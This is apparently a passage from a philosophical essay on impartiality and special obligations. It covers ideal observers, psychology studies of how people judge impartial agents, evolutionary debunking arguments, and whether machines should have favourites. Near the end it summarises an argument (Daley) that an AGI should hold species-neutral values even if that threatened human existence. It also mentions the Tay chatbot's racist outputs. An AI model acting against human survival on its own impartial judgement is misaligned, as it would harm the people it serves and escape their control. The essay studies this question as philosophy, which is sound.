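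Defining the observer as compassionate need not be circular, because we can describe compassion without using moral words. We still have to decide how compassionate the observer is and towards whom. An observer who felt exactly the same compassion for every patient, and cared about nothing else, would have the driver take the stranger, by 11 to 10, but one who also cared about keeping families close might not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty about patriotism. An observer loyal to her country is a poor guide for foreigners, but one without such loyalty may be a poor guide for everybody. Margaret Urban Walker concluded that such an idealized figure would be too far removed from actual people's lives for them to learn much from its judgements about how to live.

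### A view from nowhere

Marilyn Friedman argued that even if someone reached a perfectly impartial point of view, nobody could confirm it. Iris Marion Young went further and called the ideal of impartiality a fiction. She argued that everyone sees things from some social position and cannot fully adopt the point of view of people of a different class, race or sex. She also thought that without a passionate interest in the outcome, nobody would have a reason to resolve a moral problem.

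An ideal can be useful even if nobody reaches it. No carpenter has ever made a perfectly flat shelf, but carpenters can tell when a shelf slopes. Friedman could reply that carpenters have spirit levels and moral judges don't. That is largely right, though people do have rough tests for particular biases. An examiner can cover the names on the scripts, and the driver can ask whether the case would seem as urgent if the patient were somebody else's sister. Failing such a test is good evidence of partiality, though a person who passes may still be partial.

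Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, accepts much of this criticism but keeps the ideal. He thinks a person becomes more impartial by listening to a wide variety of people, including people from distant societies, rather than by trying to have no viewpoint. He calls this *open* impartiality, as opposed to *closed* impartiality, which considers only the members of a fixed group. Sen's main example of the closed kind is John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles for their society without knowing their own place in it. Sen praises it for making people look past their own interests, but he thinks it does little to expose prejudices that the whole society shares. Smith had given the example of educated Athenians, including philosophers, who accepted the killing of newborn babies because everybody around them did.

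Listening widely works only if people take what they hear seriously. Miranda Fricker calls it "testimonial injustice" when a hearer gives a speaker too little credit because of a stereotype. The judge must also decide what to do when the people she consults disagree. Those people have their own favourites. Their favouritism may roughly cancel out, since each person favours a different family, but a prejudice that nearly all of them share will remain however many she asks. Sen's proposal does show that an impartial judge can have attachments, since a woman who loves her sister can still ask the stranger's wife what she thinks.

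### Why judges step aside and parents don't

People in some roles, such as judges and examiners, must be impartial on almost any view. A court's verdict binds the parties, and each of them is entitled to the judge's attention. An examiner's marks are useful to employers only if they measure what the candidates know. Outsiders also can't see whether affection has influenced the result, so it matters that the judge or examiner has no obvious attachment to the people being judged.

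When a judge is attached to someone in a case, courts usually have another judge decide it, without expecting him to care about that person any less. If his cousin is a party, he passes the case to a colleague, because his love for her might distort his judgement, or at least nobody could be sure it hadn't.

A mother can't pass her son to a colleague whenever she is too fond of him to be objective, and her fondness is part of why he needs her. She also isn't usually settling a dispute in which her son and other children are entitled to equal attention from her.

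The example of the judge applies partly to parents. A mother who umpires her son's match has taken on a role like the judge's, and she should call him out when he is out. She should also want an accurate view of how well he reads before she chooses a school for him. In both cases she needs to see the facts clearly, but doing so doesn't settle how much she may do for him. The driver in the hospital case can take her sister while knowing that the stranger would gain more, so if her choice is wrong, it isn't because she misjudged the patients.

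### Believing the best of a friend

Some philosophers doubt that people can easily keep their attachments out of their beliefs. In "Friendship and Belief" (2004), Simon Keller imagined Rebecca, who is going to read her poems at a café, and her friend Eric, who knows that the poetry there is usually bad. A stranger with Eric's evidence would expect to be bored. Keller thought that a good friend would arrive inclined to think well of the poems, and that being a good friend can therefore conflict with believing what the evidence supports.

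Sarah Stroud made a related argument in "Epistemic Partiality in Friendship" (2006). When people hear that a friend has behaved badly, they look harder for flaws in the story and think of more innocent explanations. If they have to accept the facts, they draw milder conclusions about the friend's character. Stroud thought good friends do this, and ordinary standards of reasoning don't seem to allow it. If she and Keller are right, someone without attachments would have more accurate beliefs but could not be a good friend.

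Some of this may not be bias. Suppose a new colleague says that your friend of twenty years has been stealing from the office coffee fund. You have seen her walk back to a shop to return extra change, and a neutral person with your memories would doubt the story too. But such evidence doesn't explain everything Stroud describes. If you spend an evening looking for flaws in the story about your friend, and five minutes on the same story about somebody else, you will probably find more flaws in the first. Even if every flaw is real, you will end up with a biased view of the two people.

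Much of what people want from their friends doesn't require biased beliefs. You can refuse to repeat a rumour about a friend, ask for her side, and help her whether or not it's true. Rebecca presumably wants Eric to come to her reading, listen closely and hope that the poems are good. If he would have admired anything she read, his admiration would be worth less to her.

Troy Jollimore offers a better defence of the attached judge in *Love's Vision* (2011), where he argues that love is partly a way of seeing. People look at those they love with close and generous attention, and notice good qualities that an indifferent person would miss. He accepts that love can also blind them, including to the merits of other people. But an indifferent judge can also overlook merit, for example when a tired marker skims the last essay in a pile.

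Firth stipulates that his observer can vividly imagine everybody's experience. Real people mostly learn what someone's life is like by spending years with her, and they do this with very few people. The driver can tell when her sister is hiding pain, but she has no idea what the stranger's silence means. Her attachment improves her judgement of her sister but not of the stranger. This is fine when she is looking after her sister, but it is worrying when she has to compare the two patients.

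### Machines without favourites

Several writers have hoped that artificial moral agents, machines built to make or act on moral judgements, could do better than human beings. The computer scientist James Gips suggested in 1994 that a robot could live flawlessly as a moral saint, which few people do. Susan Wolf, however, was glad that nobody she cared about was a moral saint. The philosopher Eric Dietrich thought evolution had made human beings immoral, and he proposed that they leave the planet to machines, which would be "a vast improvement over us". *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) quotes Gips and Dietrich and rejects their arguments.

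In "Only Androids Can Be Ethical" (2006), Joseph Emile Nadeau argued that an action is free only if the agent has fully thought out the reasons for it. He thought that humans hardly ever do this but that a machine working by strict logical proof could, so such machines might be the first truly moral agents. This is a very high standard for freedom. Most people would give moral credit to a man who jumps into a river to save a child, even though he hasn't fully thought out his reasons.

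Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson, who build ethical machines, are more cautious. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), by Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, they agree with Dietrich that people have evolved to favour themselves and their own group, which often leads to unethical behaviour. They think designers can leave that bias out of a machine, which could then behave more ethically than most people and even set them an example. But they would not let machines act alone where there is no consensus about what is right. In the same collection, Alejandro Rosas hopes for a machine with what Kant called a holy will, free of conceit, nepotism and bias towards its own group.

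On almost any view, a judge who never got tired and had nothing to gain from a verdict would be an improvement. Having no favourites is less obviously an improvement. Dietrich, the Andersons and Rosas treat favouring one's own as a source of wrongdoing, and it often is, as when an official hires his nephew. But a father who feeds his daughter before other people's children is also favouring his own. If he is right to do so, a machine that could see no reason for it would be missing something, and its lack of attachments wouldn't show that it judges better.

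Van Wynsberghe and Robbins make four other objections to the claim that machines would be better moral judges:

- People can call a machine's judgements better only if there is some standard of moral truth to compare them with, and philosophers disagree about whether there is one and whether anyone could know it.
- Consistency is valuable only if the answers are right. A machine that made the same mistake every time would be perfectly consistent.
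- Moral judgement may require emotions, which machines lack.
- If people handed their moral decisions to machines, they might lose the ability to make them well.

In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan imagine a driver with a fraction of a second to choose between hitting a tree, which would kill the person in the car, and hitting a child. A human driver could only act on instinct, but a self-driving car might have time to take moral considerations into account, which they think is better whatever the ultimate nature of moral truth. They also argue that even if people need emotions to judge well, other kinds of agents might not. Programmers might give a machine something that functions like guilt without the feeling.

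The reply about moral truth seems right. People can tell that an umpire has improved when he stops favouring the home team, even if they have no theory of fairness. But the self-driving car's advantage in the example is its speed, not its lack of attachments. A human driver whose own daughter was in the passenger seat might want to hit the child even if she had half an hour to decide, and we cannot tell from Formosa and Ryan's argument whether she would be wrong.

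Formosa and Ryan discuss the worry that people would lose moral skill by relying on machines. They think it would be perverse to refuse help from better judges just so people could keep making worse choices themselves. People would still get plenty of practice with each other, and could use machines as advisers. Adam Poulsen compares the worry to Socrates' fear that writing would make people forgetful, which he says nobody has ever shown to be true. The comparison may not help him much, since people who write things down usually do learn less by heart, though writing was probably still worth that loss.

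Other contributors to the collection expect less from machines. Erica Neely thinks a machine might be better at keeping every factor in mind, but would otherwise be like everybody else, doing its best with principles that might be mistaken. Alan Winfield, who has built simple ethical robots, says his experiments show it is a fallacy to think a robot can resolve ethical dilemmas better than people can. Such experiments can't establish that about machines in general, and he was writing in 2019 about robots he called only minimally ethical.

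Arvan (2022), in *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, worries that a machine could have too little partiality. Designers trying to remove human failings might over-correct and produce a moral zealot like Thanos, a film villain who kills half of all living things so that the rest can live sustainably, and who regards objections as mere partiality towards the people now alive. The example is cartoonish, and an impartialist can reply that the plan is wrong because it violates everyone's rights equally. But Arvan is right that people disagree about how impartial a good agent should be, so designers must decide which kinds of partiality count as bias before they can remove it.

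### An adviser that borrows its user's values

Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu avoid some of this disagreement in "The Artificial Moral Advisor" (2018). They propose software that would help people make moral decisions without making the decisions for them. Like Firth's observer, the adviser would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, and it would gather far more information than a person could. But it would start from its user's principles and work out what they imply in each case, whereas Firth's observer gives everyone the same verdict.

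Suppose the driver tells the adviser that she gives her sister's interests 1.5 times as much weight as a stranger's. The adviser could correct her estimate of her sister's gain from 15 to 10, then tell her that by her own standards she should still take her sister, whose 10 units would count as 15 against the stranger's 11. It would tell a driver who gave everyone equal weight to take the stranger. An adviser without attachments can therefore help a person who has them to act on them with accurate information.

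This is a sensible way to deal with factual errors and inconsistency. Giubilini and Savulescu also think it would strengthen people's moral autonomy, since users would follow their own values more closely. It does much less for people whose values are bad. A consistent racist would receive racist advice unless the designers imposed limits, which they would then have to defend to users who rejected them.

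Tomczak suggests an artificial spectator, closer to Smith's, that people could question when they doubted their own judgement. It would learn from many more societies and situations than any individual meets, which might make it less parochial and bring it close to Sen's open impartiality. But Tomczak warns that a system that learned only from its users' society would repeat that society's prejudices, and that people who followed its suggestions could become more prejudiced.

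The same difficulty affects the broader claim that machines lack human bias because they did not evolve. A machine has no relatives to favour, but designers often teach it from the judgements of people who do. The Andersons' systems, for example, learn their principles from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases. Arvan mentions Tay, a chatbot that had no race of its own to promote but was making racist and genocidal statements within a day of its release in 2016.

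Suppose engineers trained a system on a thousand drivers' estimates of how much patients would gain from a lift. Each driver overrates how much her own sister would gain, but the drivers have different sisters, so these errors would largely cancel out when averaged. If most of the drivers also underrated the pain of patients from one ethnic minority, those errors wouldn't cancel out, and the system would learn the drivers' racism even though it hadn't learned their attachment to their sisters.

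Engineers can look for such errors more easily in a machine than in a person. They can give it the same case a thousand times, change only the patient's name or ethnic group, and count how often the answer changes. A human judge would remember the first case when she saw the second. This partly answers Friedman, who said that nobody could confirm that a judge was impartial. But if the engineers changed "a stranger" to "your sister" and the machine changed its advice, they would have to decide for themselves whether that was an error.

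## How people judge agents who favour no one

Philosophers on both sides often appeal to what ordinary people would think of a woman who left her sister behind to help a stranger. Psychologists have put similar cases to thousands of people. Most would rather not have such a woman as a friend or wife, but many don't think she is less moral.

### The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

For years psychologists studied utilitarian thinking mainly through sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by killing one. In the best-known case, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless somebody pushes a large man off a footbridge into its path. Researchers counted people who would push him as utilitarians. They then found that people with psychopathic traits were especially willing to push. This was odd because utilitarians are supposed to care about everybody, not mostly about themselves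 as psychopaths do.

*Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) argues that the dilemmas measure only half of utilitarianism. Utilitarians believe in impartial beneficence, but they also believe in what the paper calls instrumental harm, the view that people may harm the innocent whenever doing so produces more good overall. A person can easily accept one and reject the other. A nurse who gives half her salary to famine relief might refuse to push a man off a bridge to save five workers, while a gangster might push him without caring much about the five.

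To measure the two attitudes separately, the team built the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. They drew up 94 statements and asked 11 moral philosophers, including Peter Singer, how well each one distinguished utilitarians from other people. They cut the list to 77 and gave it to 960 people online, who marked their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7. The team then used factor analysis, which finds out which answers tend to rise and fall together. Nine statements survived, in two groups:

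- **Impartial beneficence.** Five statements say that a person must give up a leg if nothing else will save someone's life, that people should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs one, that they should care equally about all human beings and not favour those close to them, that failing to help is as bad as harming, and that it is wrong to keep money one doesn't need when it could do others a lot of good.
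- **Instrumental harm.** Four statements say that people may harm an innocent person to help several others, use political oppression for a short time if nothing else will secure general happiness, torture an innocent person to stop a bomb from killing hundreds, and sometimes let innocent people die as collateral damage.

If utilitarian thinking were a single trait, people who agreed with some of the statements would tend to agree with all of them. The team tested this with an index of how well a model fits the answers, where 1 is the best score and they wanted at least 0.95. A model with two traits scored 0.967, and 0.975 in a second sample of 282 people. A model that put 15 of the statements on a single scale scored 0.287 in the first sample, though six of those statements concerned traditional morality and were left out of the final version.

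In that second sample, 67 people scored above the midpoint on impartial beneficence but not on instrumental harm, and 50 scored above it on both. People who scored high on impartial beneficence tended to be more empathic and religious, while those who scored high on instrumental harm tended to be less empathic and have more psychopathic traits. Among moral philosophers, however, the two attitudes were strongly correlated, presumably because philosophers who accept utilitarianism feel bound to accept all of it.

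We can't learn much about impartial people from studies of people who would push a man off a bridge to save several others. The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale is also an imperfect measure of impartiality, because only one of its five statements about beneficence mentions people who are close to us, and most of the others concern self-sacrifice. A man who would give up a leg to save a stranger might still feed his own daughter before other people's children. The scale is popular despite this, and researchers have also given it to language models.

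### A worse friend but not a worse person

In *The costs of being consequentialist*, Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018) studied how people judge someone who helps strangers instead of family. In their first experiment, 192 people read one of two stories. In one, an engineer can spend her weekend cheering up her lonely mother or rebuilding houses for families who lost theirs in a flood. In the other, a grandmother who has won $2,000 can spend it on her grandson's car repairs or on mosquito nets for families at risk of malaria. Half the participants read that the woman helped her relative, and half that she helped the strangers.

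In the second and third experiments, 953 and 485 participants rated a person who had read a similar story and said what the woman in it should do. The table gives the average ratings out of 7, first for the agent who favoured family and then for the one who favoured strangers.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 5.91 / 5.93 | 5.10 / 5.04 | 5.33 / 5.30 |
| Loyal | 6.55 / 4.64 | 5.95 / 4.50 | 6.13 / 4.56 |
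| Good friend | 6.10 / 5.05 | 5.39 / 4.78 | 5.39 / 4.88 |
| Good spouse | 6.09 / 4.90 | 5.25 / 4.55 | 5.34 / 4.55 |
| Good boss | 5.33 / 5.33 | 4.75 / 4.70 | 5.02 / 4.66 |
| Good political leader | 4.53 / 5.13 | 4.08 / 4.46 | 4.50 / 4.51 |

Participants thought the impartial agent would make a clearly worse friend and spouse, but they rated both agents as almost equally moral. They slightly preferred the impartial agent as President of the United States in the first two experiments and had no preference in the third. By contrast, participants in the second experiment rated people who would kill one person to save several as much less moral than people who refused (4.37 versus 5.55).

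The two later experiments also involved small amounts of real money. In the second, participants could give up to 30 cents to the person they were rating. The researchers doubled whatever they gave, and the other person decided how much to return. Participants gave an average of 18.6 cents to the impartial partner and 18.5 cents to the partial one. In the third, participants chose whether to cooperate with a partner or cheat him, and about 71 per cent cooperated whether the partner was impartial or partial. But when asked whom they would rather have played with, 62 per cent chose the partial partner.

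Mozi's traveller would entrust his family to an impartial man, but these participants would apparently choose a partial friend. Their partial friend was a better option than the traveller's, since the partial version of Susan pays for her grandson's car. The ratings for leaders fit Mozi's argument about rulers better.

The experiments have two weaknesses. When a woman could either visit her mother or rebuild flooded houses, only 55 per cent of participants thought she should visit her mother, so many may not have seen rebuilding houses as neglecting family. The agents also differed in their reasons as well as their answers. In the later experiments, the impartial agent said that making more people happy mattered more than any duties the woman had to her mother. Participants may have disliked that remark more than the choice itself. They might have thought better of an agent who said she should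 rebuild the houses but admitted that she owed her mother a visit.

### The cousin down the hall

Singer once spent more on care for his mother, who had Alzheimer's disease, than his own principles allowed. He explained that "it is different when it's your mother". McManus, Kleiman-Weiner and Young (2020) open *What We Owe to Family* with this story and ask how people would have judged him if he had kept giving the money to strangers.

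In one story, John sees somebody moving into a flat down the hall and helps her carry her furniture. For some participants she is a stranger, and for others a cousin he hasn't spoken to in years. In another version, both women are moving in and he helps only one. In the first experiment, 209 American participants rated how good a person John was from 1 to 7. When only one woman needed help, they rated him slightly higher for helping a stranger (6.27) than for helping his cousin (6.07). When both needed help, they rated him higher for helping his cousin (5.35) than for helping the stranger (4.91).

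The second finding held up in all the everyday cases the team tested, but the first is weaker. In the later experiments, people who helped a lone stranger got no clear extra credit, and the difference reappeared only when the team combined the results. Participants also thought worse of someone who stayed home playing video games when a cousin needed help than when a stranger did. But they didn't condemn the man who chose the stranger over his cousin. In the fourth experiment, 305 participants rated him 5.80 on a scale from 1 to 9, on the good side of the midpoint, and rated the man who ignored his cousin and helped nobody 4.28.

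Participants in that experiment also rated whether the agent had fulfilled an obligation. Someone who helped a relative instead of a stranger scored 6.27, and someone who did the reverse scored 5.20. So participants seemed to think in terms of special obligations, as partialists do, rather than merely liking people who are nice to their families.

In the fifth experiment, some of the 388 participants read about people whose jobs required them to be impartial. A professor called Debbie, for example, gets emails from two students who want to discuss graduate school on their only day off. One is her cousin's daughter and the other is a stranger. Participants now thought better of agents who helped the stranger. Most philosophers take a similar view of judges and examiners.

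McManus and colleagues found that people think less well of someone who helps a stranger instead of a relative, while Everett and colleagues found almost no difference. In Everett's study, Janet could help several families who had lost their homes, whereas in McManus's, John did no more good by helping a stranger than he would have by helping his cousin. Impartial beneficence gave John no reason to prefer the stranger, so people may have wondered what he had against his cousin. The hospital drive falls between these cases, and neither team tested a gap as narrow as 11 to 10.

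A professional role may not be enough to make people impartial when a relative's life is at stake. Navarick and Moreno (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas in Hospitals*, asked 431 students to imagine deciding which of two mass-shooting victims an emergency department should treat first. The students rated a cousin or daughter as more deserving than a stranger, and said they were more likely to choose her. When the patients faced only a moderate risk of a fall, the students no longer rated a cousin as more deserving. But these students were imagining their own relatives, whereas McManus's participants were judging someone else. People who would favour their own relatives might still want a doctor to be impartial.

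People's moral judgements also depend on more than genetic relatedness. In *How social relationships shape moral wrongness judgments*, Earp, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) asked two samples, of 423 and 1,320 people, what those in various relationships should provide for each other, such as care or an even exchange of favours. The answers predicted which acts people would think wrong between siblings, housemates or colleagues better than genetic relatedness or closeness did. Participants expected romantic partners to care for each other, but expected housemates mainly to return favours. This fits better with the view that special obligations come from relationships than with the view that they come from ancestry. But both samples were American, and the study measured what people expect of each other, not whether their expectations are justified.

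### Partners and leaders in other countries

*The Effect of Impartial Beneficence on Bystander Cooperation Behavior* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 1,378 people recruited through the Chinese survey platform Credamo. The first used a story very like Godwin's fire. A firefighter called Zhang Li can save either his mother or a peace negotiator whose work might save many lives. Participants learned whom their partner in a game thought Zhang Li should save. Each player then decided how many of 100 tokens to put into a common fund, which the researchers doubled and divided equally among four players.

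Before they knew anything about their partner, participants put in about 54 tokens on average. They put in 56 when the partner would save the mother and 51 when he would save the negotiator. In the second experiment, they could give the partner up to 10 tokens, which would be tripled, and the partner could return some. They gave 6.1 to the partial partner and 4.4 to the impartial one. They also rated the impartial partner much less warm (3.76 out of 7, compared with 5.50) but no less competent. The third experiment had similar results, though they depended partly on participants' own attitudes to impartial beneficence.

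Confucian ideas about filial piety may partly explain why these results differed from those in America, where participants had trusted impartial partners with just as much money as partial ones. But the first Chinese story also had much higher stakes. People anywhere may be alarmed by someone who would let his own mother burn, but probably not by someone who would send a grandson's repair money to charity. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give the same stories to people in both countries.

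The finding about leaders seems to hold in many places. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Everett and a large international team tested nearly 24,000 people in 22 countries (*Moral Dilemmas and Trust in Leaders During a Global Health Crisis*, 2021). People had less trust in leaders who would harm some citizens to save a larger number, and more trust in leaders who would give everyone's welfare equal weight, for example by sending medicine wherever people needed it most instead of reserving it for their own country. The preference for impartial leaders is more surprising than a preference for impartial judges, since many people think a national leader owes her own citizens something extra.

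People are also wary of utilitarian advice. *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian* (Myers and Everett, 2025) reports four experiments in which 2,604 people rated human and artificial moral advisers. Participants trusted the artificial advisers less, and trusted both kinds less when the advice was utilitarian. They expected machines to give utilitarian advice. Even when they agreed with a machine's advice, they expected to disagree with it more in future than with a human adviser. This is a problem for software like the adviser that Giubilini and Savulescu proposed, though its users could at least choose its principles.

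These results are only partly about impartiality. In the first experiment, with 1,008 people in Britain, the advisers discussed whether to sacrifice one person to save others. Someone could distrust an adviser who recommends killing a bystander and still welcome one who favours no one.

### People who give a kidney to a stranger

Each year a few hundred Americans give a kidney to a stranger, which involves major surgery and a small risk of death. Kahane and colleagues cite research finding that these donors are better than other people at recognizing fear in faces and have a larger right amygdala, a brain region involved in responding to fear. People with psychopathic traits tend to show the opposite pattern. The donors also report more concern for others, so they don't resemble the cold calculator that critics of impartiality often imagine.

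Psychologists can measure how much people's concern for others declines with distance, which they call social discounting. They ask a person to imagine a list of the 100 people closest to her, from her dearest friend or relative at number 1 to a mere acquaintance at number 100. They then ask how much money she would give up so that the person at a given place could have a fixed sum. Jones and Rachlin (2006) found that the answers roughly fit a simple formula:

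V = v / (1 + kN)

Here V is the amount she would give up, N is the other person's place on the list, v is what she would give up for someone at zero distance, and k is how steeply her generosity falls as N increases. Vekaria and colleagues (2017) found that kidney donors' generosity falls less steeply than other people's.

The formula also shows that people can value strangers more without valuing their families less. Suppose that v is $80 for two women, and that k is 0.05 for one and 0.01 for the other. The first would give up about $76 for her sister, at number 1, and about $13 for an acquaintance, at number 100. The second would give up about $79 and $40. She cares three times as much about the acquaintance as the first woman does, and slightly more about her sister too. But she isn't impartial between them, because she still cares more about her sister.

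Amormino and colleagues (2022) gave the Oxford scale to about 60 kidney donors and a similar number of other people. The donors scored higher on impartial beneficence but not on instrumental harm. Their higher score on impartial beneficence is unsurprising, since one of the scale's statements says that people should feel obliged to give away a kidney. The result for instrumental harm is more informative because it suggests that people can be unusually generous to strangers without being more willing to harm someone for the greater good.

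These studies compared the donors with other people and did not follow their families. We can't learn whether donors' children feel neglected by asking the donors about hypothetical sums of money. A donor's husband may have to do all the lifting for several weeks after the operation, and a mother who has given away a kidney can't give it to her son if his own kidneys fail ten years later. Some American programmes now reduce that second risk by letting donors name relatives who will get priority if they ever need a transplant. The donors still show that a person can do a great deal for strangers without giving up her attachments, which makes them more encouraging examples than most of Wolf's moral saints.

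### What the ratings can settle

Most people would rather marry a partial person, but that doesn't show that partial people are morally better. Whether someone would be a good friend to you is a different question from whether they are a good person, and Everett's participants answered the two differently. Some of the ratings are also close to descriptions, since calling Janet less loyal when she left her mother alone for the weekend mostly repeats what she did.

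The participants also had a personal interest in the question, since almost everyone gains from having friends who would put them first. The families who needed mosquito nets weren't asked about Susan, and they might have rated her as warmer for buying the nets. This doesn't make the participants wrong, but it is a reason not to assume their preferences were neutral.

The ratings are better evidence about the results of impartiality. If people trust an impartial agent less and cooperate with her less, she can do less good, at least in roles that depend on close relationships. An impartialist should count this as a drawback, much as Mason does when she recommends that consequentialists be loyal friends. But the drawback would disappear if people came to trust such agents more, and it seems small or absent for bosses and political leaders.

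Partialists can still use the findings to show that philosophers did not invent their view. People who had probably never read Scheffler or Keller thought better of someone who helped a relative instead of a stranger, and rated him as having done more to fulfil an obligation. Many philosophers think a moral theory should fit the judgements people make after careful thought, unless there is good reason to reject them. Survey participants spend only a few minutes on each story, so their answers are weaker evidence than such judgements. The ratings also give partialists only limited support, because many participants thought the impartial agent was just as moral.

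### Whether evolution explains partiality away

Some impartialists think we have good reason to reject even widely shared intuitions about family. In "Ethics and Intuitions" (2005), Singer argued that many moral intuitions are leftovers of our evolutionary past and should carry little weight. The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene had made a related point in "From Neural 'Is' to Moral 'Ought'" (2003). He suggested that people feel compelled to help an injured person in front of them, but not a starving one far away, because their ancestors had no means of helping anyone at a distance. The argument applies to the hospital drive roughly as follows:

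1. People feel that they should favour their families largely because ancestors who did so left more descendants.
2. Evolution would have given people this feeling whether or not they really had special obligations.
3. A feeling that people would have either way is poor evidence that they have such obligations.
4. Therefore the feeling that the driver should take her sister is poor evidence that she should.

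The biology behind the first step is well established. Under William Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours helping a relative when the benefit to her, multiplied by her relatedness to the helper, exceeds the helper's loss. Full sisters have a relatedness of one half, so the sister's 10 units count as 5, while the stranger's 11 count as almost nothing. Navarick and Moreno describe an older experiment that fits this pattern. When people imagined choosing whom to rescue from a burning building, their willingness to help fell steeply as relatedness decreased. When they imagined doing a small favour, they were hardly more willing to help cousins than acquaintances.

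But people also feel strong obligations to friends and spouses, with whom they usually share no recent ancestors. Everett and colleagues suggest that people who felt bound by duties to particular others attracted more cooperative partners, and so did better. If so, evolution favoured loyalty partly because other people benefit from having loyal friends. Contractualists would say that this benefit is one reason loyalty is good. This evolutionary explanation doesn't discredit the intuition nearly as much as one based only on shared genes.

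A more general reply is that the argument would undermine impartial intuitions too. In "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006), Sharon Street argued that evolution has shaped people's values in general, so it is hard to discard some of them because they evolved and keep the rest. Peter DeScioli and Robert Kurzban have proposed an evolutionary explanation of impartial judgement. When two people quarrel, bystanders who each back their own friends can end up in a large and damaging fight, which they can avoid by all siding against whoever broke a rule. If they are right, people may be drawn to impartial rules because these kept their ancestors out of fights, and that has no more to do with moral truth than the evolutionary benefits of helping relatives do.

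In "The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason" (2012), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer argued that evolution could hardly have favoured Sidgwick's principle of equal concern for complete strangers, since such concern would have led people to give away what their own children needed. They concluded that people must have reached the principle by reasoning. This is a good point about the most demanding kind of impartiality, which DeScioli and Kurzban's theory doesn't explain. It also has some historical support, because thinkers as different as Mozi and Sidgwick reached similar ideas by argument.

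In "Evolution and Impartiality" (2014), Guy Kahane replied that Sidgwick's principle is no use until we know what is good for people. The belief that pain is bad has an obvious evolutionary explanation, since animals that didn't mind injuries would soon have died from them. Impartialists can answer that people know pain is bad by feeling it rather than by intuition. That is plausible for my own pain, but I don't feel a stranger's pain, so I need a further step to conclude that it gives me as much reason to act as my own or my sister's does. Sidgwick thought that step was self-evident, but many partialists find it just as evident that they owe their sisters more than they owe strangers.

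There is also some doubt about whether people start out partial and reason their way to wider concern. In *Does Distance Matter?*, Marshall and Wilks (2024) questioned 406 American adults and children aged five to nine, and found that six-year-olds were more inclined than older children and adults to think strangers were obliged to help one another. This suggests that people learn some of the limits they put on their duties to strangers while growing up. It doesn't show that the children were impartial, because they weren't choosing between a stranger and their own mothers.

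The evolutionary argument is strongest against intuitions that rest on ancestry alone. The driver who learned from a DNA test that the other patient was her half-sister may feel drawn to this woman she has never met. If she can't point to anything they have shared or owe each other, she has good reason to suspect that evolution fully explains the feeling. She and the sister she grew up with have years of help and affection between them, which would still matter to her if she discovered that one of them was adopted.

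## Whether an artificial agent should have favourites

Suppose an ambulance service uses software to decide where to send its last free vehicle. One patient would gain 10 units of benefit from it and another would gain 11. The software should send it to the patient who would gain 11, and strict impartialists and partialists have no reason to disagree, because the software isn't related to either patient. They disagreed about the woman driving her own car because one of the patients was her sister.

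Partialists can approve of an impartial machine without changing their view of people. If special obligations come from relationships, an agent without relationships has no such obligations to break by treating everybody alike. Contractualists can agree, since a rule against favourites places no burden on an agent with no relationships to give up.

### Better, or free of a demand

It doesn't follow that the software is morally better than the driver. A man who has never borrowed money has no unpaid debts, but that doesn't make him more honest than a neighbour who borrows and always repays. On the partialist view, the software is like the man without debts, because the driver faces a demand that the software doesn't, and the software deserves no credit for never failing to meet it.

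The software might still do better than the driver in some respects. It won't overestimate how much a sister would benefit, and it may send help where the help does more good. It may also do wrong less often, because it has fewer duties to break. But none of this shows that it has better motives or a better character.

Impartialists will instead say that the driver's wish to favour her sister tempts her to act wrongly, and that the software has no such temptation. People usually admire someone more for resisting a temptation than for never feeling it, which is why it matters to the story of Fu Tun that he loved his son. But Kant ranked a holy will, which nothing can tempt, above a human one. An impartialist who agrees with Kant can call the software better, though its engineers seem to deserve much of the credit.

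All of this assumes that machines have no relationships. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation*, describe chatbots that act as tutors, companions and romantic partners, and note that repeated, personal conversations can feel like a lasting relationship. Kolodny thought that a long history of encounters gives people reasons for special concern. If the same applies to machines, a chatbot that has talked to a widow every evening for two years may have reason for special concern for her, since it has had more encounters with her than most of her cousins have.

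The chatbot probably doesn't care about the widow, though she may well care about it. Earp and colleagues think AI systems probably have no conscious experience, and point out that these systems don't get tired. A friend who sits up with the widow until three in the morning gives up sleep for her, while the chatbot could talk to a million other people at the same time. Scheffler derived special obligations from the reasons people have to value their relationships. His argument gives no such obligations to a machine that can't value anything for its own sake, but it would apply to a future machine that could, as it does to us.

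However, if the company that runs the chatbot has encouraged the widow to rely on her evening conversations, it may owe her some warning before it switches the chatbot off, much as a friend can't fairly disappear without notice.

### Machines that would not put humans first

Some researchers want advanced AI to favour the human species. Luke Muehlhauser and Nick Bostrom argued that humanity needs human-friendly AI to survive machines far more intelligent than people. Boyles and Joaquin (2020) are more pessimistic. In *Why friendly AIs won't be that friendly*, they expect that such machines would not be very friendly in the end.

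In *Two arguments against human-friendly AI*, Daley (2021) argues that if people can build artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual task a person can, they should give it species-neutral values. The AI would then take account of every moral patient, meaning every being whose interests matter morally. Daley thinks people would have this duty even if the impartial AI threatened human existence.

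One of his two arguments concerns beings that already exist, and the other concerns possible beings that are not human. The argument about existing beings goes roughly like this:

1. Many animals are moral patients, and species alone doesn't make a being's interests matter less.
2. An AI that put humans first would sacrifice large animal interests to protect smaller human ones.
3. People should not build a powerful agent that would do this if they could build an impartial one instead.
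4. Therefore they should build the impartial one.

The argument has some force, because a machine that served only human wishes might make factory farming cheaper and more efficient, and most people who have visited a battery farm would hesitate to call that progress. But human-friendly AI need not ignore animals, because many humans care about them. It would protect hens as far as the people it served wanted it to, though Daley could fairly reply that human concern has so far done little for hens.

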